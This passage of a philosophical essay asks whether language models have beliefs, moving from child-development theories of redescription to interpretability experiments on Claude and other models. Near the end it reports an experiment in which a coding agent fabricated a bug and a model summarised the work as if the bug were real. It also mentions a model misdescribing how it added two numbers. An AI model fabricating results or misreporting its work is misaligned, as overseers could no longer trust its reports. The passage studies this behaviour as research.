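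The change with age has held up better. *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle* (Picard and Vinter, 2005), a review of the research, confirms that older children make more changes of this sort, though the wording of the request also matters. *Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development* also lists support for the wider theory from studies of language, mathematics and physics. So the drawings are good evidence that flexibility grows, but only weakly support the explanation that the mind unlocks a fixed routine.

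### Paloma learns to swap an arm and a leg

A second commentary explains the same drawings without redescription. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, describes an imaginary child called Paloma, who has concepts of heads, arms and legs before she can draw a person. She uses them to work out a drawing routine: a small circle for the head, a bigger one below it for the body, then two legs and two arms. With practice the routine becomes automatic. She can then run it but cannot access its parts, which are now linked to one another and no longer to her concepts.

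Later, Paloma can use her old concept of a leg to find the leg in the routine and leave it out. Later still, she can rearrange the concepts themselves. She can swap *arm* and *leg* in thought and apply the result to the routine, which gives her a man with an arm where a leg should be. Her new processes act on concepts and a routine that she already had.

Abrahamsen thinks this is more economical than adding new representations. But she admits that a general ability to rearrange concepts ought to improve many skills at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each area of knowledge develops on its own schedule. Abrahamsen also points out that in several areas Karmiloff-Smith's data put the implicit level at age three or four, the second level at five, and the third at six or seven, which looks rather like a common timetable. Abrahamsen concludes that the choice is not easy and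 that researchers need to build models of both kinds and compare them with the data.

Paloma is a problem for the view that having beliefs requires redescription. She draws the same pictures as the children in Karmiloff-Smith's studies and can access the parts of what she knows. It would be strange to deny that she has beliefs just because her mind reused an old concept of a leg instead of storing a new description of the routine. Whether a system can access its knowledge seems to matter more than how it gained that access.

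### Why training is only the start

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought ordinary networks were good models of the implicit level. McClelland had built one that judged which side of a balance would go down. Like children, it first used only the number of weights on each side, and later also used their distance from the middle. McClelland remembers Karmiloff-Smith telling him after a 1987 talk that he had dealt with part of the problem but not the part she considered more important. She and Clark wrote in their joint paper that a network stops learning at the point where humans begin to redescribe what they already know.

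In superposed storage, the same weights hold everything a network has learned. Abrahamsen credits this arrangement with networks' ability to generalise and to survive damage, but Clark and Karmiloff-Smith object that it makes it practically impossible to use different aspects of the knowledge "independently of one another". For example, NETtalk distinguishes vowels from consonants, but only an analyst with statistical tools could get at that distinction.

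Evans's generality constraint, which the paper also discusses, requires a thinker to be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts. If a child can think of a leg only as the fourth thing she draws, she has no ability to think of legs that could help explain her other thoughts about them. Once her knowledge of legs is separate from the drawing routine, she can combine it with what she knows about horses, tables or missing limbs. Redescription would therefore explain how a creature that starts with interwoven skills comes to meet the constraint on its structural reading.

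Dennett warns against exaggerating how isolated skills are from one another. A trained pianist has practised only with her hands, but she will probably find the pedals of an organ easier than a beginner does. Rats that have learned a maze have learned how to reach the food, not just a series of leg movements. Some of what a learner acquires in one skill is available to other skills before any redescription.

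### Pruning a copy

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested a starting point for building a network that redescribes its knowledge, though they did not build one. They pointed to skeletonization, a technique Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had invented, which tests how much each unit of a trained network matters and removes the least useful ones. For example, a network might use four hidden units to judge whether milk is fresh. If removing the units one at a time causes 30, 14, 2 and 0 extra mistakes in a hundred cartons, the technique would delete the last two.

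The smaller network is a little less accurate, but it is simpler and may be easier for other processes to use. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed pruning a copy and keeping the original. The full network could then go on judging milk while the simpler copy helped with something new, such as cheese. Abrahamsen calls this the most original suggestion in their paper, but for several reasons she doubts that it would work.

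Children seem to copy much less than a whole network. In a study by Abrahamsen and Barbara Landau, children built small families out of dolls. When asked for a grandmother, many six-year-olds chose a child and a grey-haired woman, with no parent in between. They had probably copied the meaning of "mother" and made the woman older. In a network, the meaning of one word corresponds to the activity that the word produces, not to everything the network has learned. A network that has learned "mother" may also treat "grandmother" similarly without copying anything.

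The copy also has to connect with the new task. Suppose a network has learned that the amount of clay in a ball stays the same when someone rolls it into a sausage, and a copy of the network has to learn the same about weight. The units do not carry the labels that researchers write on diagrams, so it is unclear how the system could match the old inputs to the new ones. And since the new task may be just as complicated as the old one, the copy might need its missing units back.

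Abrahamsen's last doubt, the most serious for the drawings, is that a simple network that has learned a routine runs its steps together, and removing units may not separate them. In the milk example, the two remaining units might respond mainly to the age of the carton and the temperature of the fridge. A researcher could then describe the copy more easily than the original network, but nothing in the copy would treat age and temperature as two things to think about. Abrahamsen suggests that a chain of small networks, one for each step, might be a better model of a routine from the start.

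Later experiments by Andrew Lampinen, which McClelland describes, came closer by a different route. In them, one pattern of activity specifies the weights of another network, and so describes that network's knowledge. A further network can then transform the description. It learned to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and could do the same for games on which it had not practised this. Another process can therefore work on knowledge that would otherwise be stored in the weights. But McClelland points out that Lampinen set up these transformations himself, whereas the children Karmiloff-Smith studied redescribe their knowledge without being told to.

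### A condition for thinking, or an explanation of flexibility?

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith clearly locate an important difference inside the system, but it is less clear that they make it a condition for having beliefs. In a passage that Dennett quotes, they say that a difference in "redescriptive architecture" may group us with some higher mammals that have no language, but separate us from hamsters, sea slugs and standard networks. They do not say there that hamsters have no beliefs. Their complaint that networks fail to model the later changes in children is also about explaining development rather than belief.

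Dartnall quotes a stronger phrase of theirs, "a genuine joint in the natural order". This could mean a division between thinkers and everything else, or between two kinds of thinker. On balance, the quoted passages fit the more modest claim that redescription explains why human thought is so flexible and marks off an important kind of mind.

Dartnall himself suggests the stronger claim that only a creature that redescribes what it has learned from the world has thoughts at all. He imagines a beaver that keeps putting a log back in a dam where it won't stay. He says the beaver thinks the log should go there but does not have the thought that it should, because it cannot get at its own knowledge. A computer, by contrast, can get at its data but did not acquire them through contact with the world. To support his claim, Dartnall asks what grounds we have for believing that intentional states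 could arise in any other way. He admits that philosophers call this sort of argument "the best bad argument in philosophy", and it does seem to leave most of the burden of proof on his opponents.

PhilArchive's *Citations of The Cognizer's Innards* lists the paper as a 1991 University of Sussex report. If that date is right, it complicates the story of Clark's change of mind, because he was working on the inner architecture of flexible minds while also arguing that folk psychology makes few claims about what is inside us. The two projects are compatible as long as redescription only explains what people can do.

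As a condition for belief, redescription would succeed where normative depth had trouble, because it would rule out Block's table. The table could contain an instruction for drawing a house with wings, and an apology for every badly drawn leg, but however well it draws, it has no skill whose parts it could put to a new use. Structure would then have a constitutive role in belief. But the condition would also rule out a creature with flexible knowledge from birth, since it never had to redescribe anything. This is another reason to require access to one's knowledge and leave open how a system comes to have it.

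### Does access depend on language?

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith object to theories that trace what is special about human thought to public language. They say such theories "get the cart before the horse", because our ability to use language is more plausibly a result of our ability to redescribe what we already know. Dennett, who had defended such a theory, replies that the ability to redescribe may itself depend on learning a language.

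He imagines a mother who says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" to a small child. The words are hardly more than sounds to the child, but she starts repeating them near the stove, and at other times too. She gets into the habit of commenting on what she does, in a mixture of real words and nonsense that she only half understands. Once the words are familiar, she can recognise them apart from the situations in which she first heard them. In time she can drop the sounds and make up silent labels of her own, which she can store, compare and think about, as scientists study photographs of an event that was too fast to follow.

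Dennett explains what a label needs with the example of someone searching thousands of shoe boxes for a key. It helps to mark each box after looking inside, but a faint smudge won't do, since some boxes may have smudges already. The mark must be easy to recognise as a mark. A word meets this requirement even for a child who doesn't yet know what it means, and Dennett thinks that is how she can begin to label things before she understands her labels.

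On this account, a concept in the full sense is an inner label that one can examine. Dennett answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether a dog has a concept of a cat. The dog can pick out cats, but it cannot wonder whether cats are animals or whether it knows what cats are. A polar bear copes with snow far better than a lion would, but it cannot consider snow in general. Fridland, in *Skill learning and conceptual thought*, similarly distinguishes the ability to apply a concept in many situations from the ability to think of it apart from any of them. Dennett's dog might have some of the first ability, but it lacks the second.

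Dennett calls his proposals hunches and expects the truth to be more complicated. Research on infants gives some reason to agree. Mandler (2008), in *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts*, proposes that babies form their first concepts, such as *animal* and *container*, by simplifying information about how things are arranged and move in space. In her view, this redescription allows recall, inference and simple problem solving before language. If she is right, redescription can begin without words, though words may greatly extend it. *First thoughts* questions whether infants need to recode anything for this, since their first concepts might still be perceptual in form and would count as concepts because of how infants use them.

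Clark later gave language more credit than the remark about the cart suggests. In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) argues that we can explain high-level human thought only if we take seriously what human-made structures, including linguistic symbols, do for our minds.

### Looking back at a mistake

The strong form of the normative test requires a system to recognise its own mistakes, and it is hard to see how it could do this without some access to what it knows. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, imagines that he has just fallen over a cliff after moving his left leg forward. He tells himself not to do that again, but he has to work out what "that" was. Never moving his left leg would be the wrong lesson, as would never walking before supper or when the daffodils are out. He has to identify which feature of his action made it a mistake, so he needs a description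 of the action that he can examine.

Backpropagation also traces errors to their sources, but the training procedure does this, and the network is only changed by the result. If the girl who called a fox a dog has redescribed her knowledge of dogs, she can compare what she remembers of the animal in the garden with what she now takes dogs to be like, and see for herself which feature misled her. This gives Clark part of the account of judging that was missing from normative depth.

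Passing the strong test may not require a child to put her mistake into words. At the second of Karmiloff-Smith's levels, a child can use the parts of her knowledge for new purposes without being able to report them. She might notice that her present answer conflicts with her earlier one, and correct other answers that depended on the earlier one. If so, a creature without language could in principle pass the test, though an observer would find it difficult to tell this from an ordinary change of habit. The infants in Mandler's account can recall and infer, which is a start, but an infant can recall where a toy was without judging that she had been wrong about it.

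Dennett doubts that animals get this far. Rats may seem to learn from a mistake when they change what they eat immediately after being sick once, but they do this only for particular cues connected with food, and most of their other learning is slow. He therefore sees a specialised mechanism and no general talent. Chimpanzees are a harder case. Fridland reports an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten in which chimpanzees and children watched someone open a box with a series of movements, one of which was useless. The chimpanzees left out the useless movement once they had identified it, but the children went on copying it. Fridland takes this as a sign that the children were interested in how to do a thing as well as in the result, an interest that helps people refine skills and reuse their parts. But the chimpanzees had also separated one step from a sequence and dropped it, which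 is at least a little like drawing a man without a leg.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggest that some higher mammals may redescribe their knowledge, and these might include Stich's cat. If the cat cannot do this, it lacks a concept of food that it could examine and find mistaken, but it can still turn out to be wrong about where the food is if the cupboard is empty.

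## What has been found inside language models

A language model can write that it has noticed a mistake, but it learned to write from human text, in which people often apologize for mistakes. Its statement is therefore weaker evidence that it noticed one than the same statement from a child would be. Researchers can partly make up for this by looking inside the model, which they can do far more thoroughly than with any brain.

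### How a model writes, and how researchers look inside

A language model treats text as a series of tokens. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). In training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. To write, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, selects a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

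Inside the model, each token of the text has its own list of activations. At first the list encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer then adds information, some of which the attention mechanism fetches from earlier tokens. The model converts the final layer's list into its prediction.

Researchers look for directions in these lists. A direction is a pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Suppose a list has only three numbers, (5, 1, 3). The first measures how strongly *spider* is present, the second measures *ant*, and the third covers everything else. A researcher can remove *spider* by changing the 5 to 0, or exchange the two animals by changing the list to (1, 5, 3). If the model gives the right answer for ants after the exchange, the later layers must have been using those numbers. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and a direction usually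 involves most of them, so changing one concept tends to disturb others.

### The look-up table as a hypothesis to refute

Millière and Buckner suggest assuming at first that a language model is a real version of Block's machine, and then checking whether the evidence refutes this. They compare this approach to a rule in animal psychology, where researchers first try to explain clever behaviour by something simple, such as a reflex.

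The assumption has some basis. A model's training text may contain trillions of tokens, including conversations by hundreds of millions of people. Networks can also learn random labels for millions of examples, which they can only do by memorising them. Lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4, document cases where its models reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word. If a test question was in the training text, we learn little from a right answer.

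Shieber's calculations already rule out a complete table for conversations of any length. It is still worth testing whether a model stores many fragments and joins them together. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds this idea in a well-known description of language models as systems for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from their training text. That phrase might describe only the model's task, which is to produce likely sequences. If it describes the method, a model should fail on cases unlike those it has stored, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

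Yetman uses two experiments to argue that this prediction is sometimes false. In the first, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. At its best, 99.99 per cent of the moves it produced were legal. They then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. On ordinary games, which included the missing lines, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. It could not have found its moves for the missing lines in a store of games it had seen. But the scores do not show whether it kept track of the whole board or relied on many local rules about which squares usually become available.

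In the other experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired a colour's name with its numerical code, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. They then shifted all the codes systematically, so that orange, for instance, had a new code but was still the same distance from red. The model scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the codes at random. Neither memorised pairs nor copying the name of the nearest example would have helped with the shifted codes. The model was still wrong most of the time, though the scoring was strict and would have marked "wine" as a mistake for "dark red".

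Yetman does not think such behaviour proves what is going on inside. Suppose Maha usually drives home by a memorised route, but today has to collect her children from school first, and she gets home with them. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she had failed to get home, she might still have had a good map but run into roadworks.

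Yetman therefore gives four conditions that together are enough for a system to represent something. An inner state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that still works when circumstances change a little, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Maha's map meets these conditions for streets if she navigates by it. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink for her, because nothing she does depends on that information. Yetman leaves open whether representations in this sense amount to concepts or beliefs.

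A defender of the look-up hypothesis might cite the writer Ted Chiang, who compares a language model to a blurred photograph of the web. On this view, the model stores its text in compressed form, and its output looks original only because compression has blurred the text. Yetman replies that compression may be how a model comes to have representations. The adding network is an example, because its circles needed smaller weights than its memorised answers.

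### Features that many inputs share

To show that a model has representations, researchers have to find and change them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) surveys what researchers have found. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time.

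Templeton and colleagues (2024) found millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it, mentioned it in another language or showed it in a picture. It reached its highest values only when the input involved the bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or famous sights. Normally, when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

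The intervention shows that the feature can affect what the model writes in a way that fits the feature's apparent content. However, the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, so the result is little evidence of what it contributes to an ordinary sentence.

Beckmann and Queloz see such features as the first of three kinds of understanding. The second is connecting features to form a fact, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The third is finding a principle behind many facts, as when a network stops memorising sums and starts computing them. They think one model contains a hierarchy of mechanisms, which also includes memorised passages, counts of word sequences and shallow rules of thumb, and that we should ask which of them is responsible for a given answer.

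This seems a better question than whether the whole model is a look-up table. But a single inner state that responds to many descriptions of the bridge meets only half of the generality test. The model must also be able to combine that state with many different properties.

### One representation in many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of recombination. The researchers studied several of Anthropic's later models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. It averages across a thousand texts, because a direction that leads to the token in only one of them may have little to do with the token's meaning.

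One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout from the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, as in the list of three numbers above, the model answered 6. They repeated this with fifty questions that also depended on an unstated middle step. The answer changed to match the new middle step in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

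Another experiment comes closer to Evans's test. Gurnee and colleagues used separate prompts to ask for France's capital, language and continent, and made the same exchange of *France* for *China* in each. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. It was therefore using one inner representation of a country to answer several different questions, much as one drawing of Ana's head was used in all four pictures of her. Block's table has no part that could be exchanged in this way.

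The researchers tested the exchange on sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. It produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. It tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so the model may have represented those concepts in some other way.

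#### Is the middle step real?

Neel Nanda, who had studied the adding network, considered a simpler explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might never identify France. It might instead add a general direction for French things to another for capital cities and get Paris. Exchanging *France* for *China* would then change the answer only because it also exchanged part of the direction for French things.

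If the simpler explanation is right, exchanging the answers directly should work at about the same depth in the network as exchanging the countries. Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the countries took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the country before it has computed the city. Nanda finds this convincing and reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer that anyone can download. But on some prompts he examined in Qwen, the two exchanges worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may be right in some cases.

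Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They built a separate representation of each middle step by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They divided this representation into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions further on.

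#### Between two countries

These models also show something like de Sousa's digitality, by which a scribe decides which letter was meant. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a numerical mixture of two countries' names. In the early layers, the activations lay between those for the two countries, in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other, and switched abruptly at a certain ratio.

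The model therefore has something in common with a system of symbols, though nobody built symbols into it. However, the input was artificial, and combining a country with a property requires keeping track of roles as well as settling on the country. The lens produces a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. The readouts for "Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana" could be identical. A model that answers questions about both sentences correctly must represent the difference somehow, but these experiments do not show whether it uses one reusable code for Ana in both roles, as Smolensky's networks did.

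### Knowledge the model uses but cannot always report

Much of the information Sonnet 4.5 uses is unavailable to the rest of the system, as was the knowledge in the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith criticised. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can make some of it available when a question requires it.

The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have had information about their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65. The model could also use the count for something new. When asked for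 the first letter of the number, it answered "F" without the swap and "S" with it.

The pattern held for nearly all of the eleven passages they tried. In a related experiment with eight passages, they replaced *Spanish* with *French* while the model processed a question about a Spanish text. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, whereas before the swap it had given Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

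This kind of recoding is at least part of what redescription was meant to achieve. But the model does it within a single answer, whereas a child who has redescribed a skill keeps the new version. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what makes information enter the part of the network that the lens can read.

In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. With the widest range, the model failed almost all questions that had an unstated middle step. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding an answer in a passage. It solved school mathematics problems much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced what it could no longer hold internally. So a model can do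 much that looks intelligent without the representations that serve many purposes. The results depend on the lens, which has directions only for single tokens and may miss concepts that take several tokens to express.

### Facts filed under one name

One part of a language model does resemble a look-up table. Nanda explains how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". When the model reaches "Jordan", it combines that token with "Michael" and uses the combination like a database key to retrieve basketball, Chicago and other things connected with Jordan. It does this before it reaches the word "sport". A later step selects basketball.

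This arrangement may explain a failure that Berglund and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They gave GPT-3 and Llama-1 additional training on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the child when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. If a model stores a fact under the name that comes first, it cannot look the fact up from the other name.

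The result for celebrities is hard to interpret, because people write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and usually mention him first. The invented facts avoid that problem, but the models learned them during brief additional training, which may not work like their original training. It is unclear how far current models share the weakness. A newer model might answer the reverse question without storing facts in a form that works in both directions, either because its training text stated the fact in both orders or because it listed some candidates and checked each of them.

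The failure looks like the phrase-book gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but it isn't quite a failure of the generality test, which does not cover what a thinker can infer. The same models could reverse a statement that was in their prompt, so they could process the reversed sentence. They lacked a way to get from one stored fact to another with the same meaning. People have milder versions of this problem, for example when they can translate a foreign word into English but cannot recall it from the English.

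Some rules of thumb are stronger evidence against the claim that a model grasps sentence structure. Yetman cites work by McCoy and colleagues (2019) on the language model BERT, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on whether the two sentences used the same words. By that rule, "Ana was praised by Ben" implies "Ana praised Ben". A system that follows the rule treats a thought and its recombination as the same, but may still score well if few test questions contain such pairs. BERT is old and far smaller than current models, so the result is mainly a warning about how to interpret test scores.

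### A sum done one way and explained another

A language model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, so we can't rely on asking it whether it looked the answer up. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum. Another responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and favoured answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

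The model presumably learned the explanation from text in which people explain sums, while training shaped its method only by whether the answers were right. The researchers traced the method in a simplified replacement for the network, so some details may be wrong, and we can't tell from one example how often models misdescribe themselves. The explanation is still a good reason to accept that the answer is 95, and is false only as an account of how the model reached it.

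Dehaene and colleagues compare this with human beings, who also invent explanations of what they did. In experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. People seem to introspect better on slow calculations with several steps, and models show some sign of the same. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found 21, then 42 and then 49 in readouts from successively later layers. The result of each step was therefore in a form that the model can often report, even if the way it did each addition was not. Similarly, you may know that you got 15 from 6 and 9 without knowing how you retrieved it.

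### Apologies and detected errors

Like the account of carrying the 1, an apology can fail to reflect what happened inside the model. Suppose a model says that 17 times 23 is 381, the same mistake as in Block's table, then apologizes and changes the answer to 391 when the user asks whether it is sure. It may have found the error, or it may only have responded to the user's doubt. One can test this by asking the same question after a correct answer. If the model gives up 391 just as readily, it is responding to the doubt. A better test would be to find the inner state that marks 381 as wrong, remove it, and see whether the model still corrects the answer.

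Early results with the first kind of test were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models including GPT-4 to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them which were wrong. The reviews did not generally improve the answers and sometimes made them worse. Newer models are trained to write out long chains of reasoning, in which they often check earlier steps, so this finding may not hold for them. It does show that a model can write criticism of its own answers without being able to tell which ones are wrong.

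Gurnee and colleagues also found the opposite, an inner sign of trouble with no correction. They wrote the start of the model's reply so that it chose an option it would normally reject. "BUT" then appeared in the readout, yet the model continued without arguing for the option it would normally prefer. In another experiment, they told the model not to think about a particular concept. When the concept appeared in the readout anyway, "damn" and words for failure sometimes appeared with it.

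The model has read many sentences in which "damn" follows a failure, and the readout could reflect that association without anything else in the network using it. The result therefore may not mean that the model noticed a mistake. Dehaene and colleagues had suggested testing whether such models represent their own errors, their confidence and the limits of their knowledge. They describe the "damn" result as similar to error monitoring, which seems about right.

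A training experiment connects a model's inner states with what it discloses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 each of 27 long work records in which a software agent had looked for a bug, found none, and created one by editing the program. Haiku 4.5 had to summarise the agent's progress as if it had done the work itself. A second model scored each summary from 0, for openly disclosing the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real, and the average score was 0.25.

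The researchers next trained the model on other tasks, never on the summaries, and interrupted those tasks with a request to reflect on what it was doing. After this training, the average fell to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readout before the model began to write. When the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the average rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original model.

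The model's admissions therefore depended on its inner representations, unlike the apologies in Block's table. But inventing a bug is dishonesty rather than a mistake, and the directions that mattered were about honesty in general. The experiment shows what made the model more willing to admit a known fault, but not how a model would discover a fault it had missed. In a second set of tests, where the model's role required it to deceive users, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

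### How the models do on the two tests

Current language models pass the generality test by most ordinary standards, if it is read as a test of behaviour. They can write about and answer questions about almost any combination of familiar people and properties, including many that nobody can have written down before. Under a very strict version that allowed no gaps in inference, the reversal failure would count against them, but many human lapses would also count against people.

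On the structural reading, language models partly pass. The experiment with France and China is good evidence that one reusable representation helps explain several abilities, which is what Heck asked for. Nobody built this representation into the model, whereas Smolensky chose his codes himself. But the exchange failed in about half of the trials even at double strength, and the evidence that models represent who does what to whom is much thinner than the evidence that they represent single concepts. The look-up table is no longer a reasonable default explanation of everything a model does, though it remains a good explanation of some of it.

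Models easily pass the weak form of the normative test on the behavioural reading, since the best description of what they write often includes a false claim. For the structural reading, Beckmann and Queloz draw on an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives an inner state a function, much as natural selection gives one to a heart. If a state's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, activating it for something else is an error. But training rewards good predictions of text, and when a novel moves the bridge to Paris, the prediction that suits the novel is false about the bridge. So, as with the thermostat beside the hot lamp, it is not obvious whether the state's function is to track the bridge or to track what people write about it.

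For the strong form, the behavioural evidence is mixed. Models do correct themselves, but a correction is much stronger evidence if the model also keeps its right answers when someone questions them. On the structural reading, models have something that Network A and the nearest-neighbour learner lacked, because their earlier answer stays in the text and the attention mechanism can retrieve it for comparison. Nobody has yet shown in these experiments that a model compares its answer with a standard, represents the answer as wrong, and corrects it for that reason. Even if a model does, it may make the same mistake about 17 times 23 for the next user, because, as Dehaene and colleagues point out, a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged.

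## Whether inner workings or behaviour should decide for language models

Researchers have found inner states that language models reuse across many questions, but no clear case of a model correcting an answer because it represents that answer as wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much such findings matter. Some think we have to look inside a model before crediting it with thought, while others think talking to it is a better guide.

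### Grzankowski's case for looking inside

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a long series of tasks, drawing on psychological research, and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence. They judged it only by its outputs. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects to this method. His argument has three premises:

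1. A system thinks only if it uses its inner states partly because of what they mean.
2. A system that does not do this can still produce intelligent-looking outputs.
3. Behavioural tests work for children and crows because we already know that their brains resemble ours in important ways, and we have no such knowledge about language models.

It follows that a language model could pass these tests without thinking, and that we have to find out how it produces its answers.

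Grzankowski illustrates mimicry with Clever Hans, a horse who tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 times 2. Hans was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. Researchers discovered this by testing his behaviour more carefully, for example with a questioner who did not know the answer, so his case supports only the need for better behavioural tests. Block's look-up table supports the stronger conclusion that behaviour alone cannot decide the question. So does an octopus imagined by Bender and Koller, which listens in on a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts replying to both. The octopus learns, unlike the table, but Grzankowski thinks the meaning of the messages does not explain its replies.

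He draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain what such a response would involve. Suppose an animal has a brain state that reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. Reaching up at those moments gets the animal food, so learning connects the state to reaching. The state now causes the reaching because it indicates fruit. A reflex is different, because nothing you think explains why your leg moves when a doctor taps your knee.

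Grzankowski applies this idea to two experiments. In the first, GPT-2 Small supplies the last word of a sentence saying that John and Mary went shopping and that John then gave some milk to somebody. It outputs "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) traced this to a mechanism that finds the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it takes no account of who is giving something to whom. He is more impressed by the second experiment, which used a model trained on Othello moves. Li and colleagues read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they altered this inner board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. If the model uses the inner board because of what it represents, Grzankowski says, it shows a real spark of intelligence.

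The mechanism for names should also fail in predictable ways. In "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary saw that John was thirsty and gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the rule excludes both, though any reader would say "John". The model may have other ways of handling such a sentence, but someone who knew only its behaviour could also test whether it fails. Structure plays an evidential role here. To give it a constitutive role, Grzankowski needs his claim about what thinking is, and he admits he has no full theory of thinking. Dretske's standard may also be easy to meet. Even NETtalk might qualify, since training strengthened its pattern for vowels because the pattern helped it pronounce them.

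### Representations without settled goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein agree that inner representations matter, but think that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The system's inner states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, with training as the selection process.

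They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of these conditions, and that not all the evidence is favourable. Some researchers suggest that the Othello model uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its moves. If so, the model could represent the board without reasoning about the game in the ordinary sense.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, provide some of the best evidence that language models do have them. An agent can divide a task into steps, write a program, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. We naturally describe it as wanting the program to work and believing that the bug is in a certain file.

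The fact that the user sets the agent's goals doesn't seem to rule out desires, since an employee can want to fix a fault because her manager asked her to. Nor does starting each session without memories of earlier ones seem to rule out beliefs, since a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs about the room she is in. The more serious problem, as Goldstein and Levinstein recognise, is that small changes in wording can greatly change what a model does, so it is hard to see everything it does as serving the same goals.

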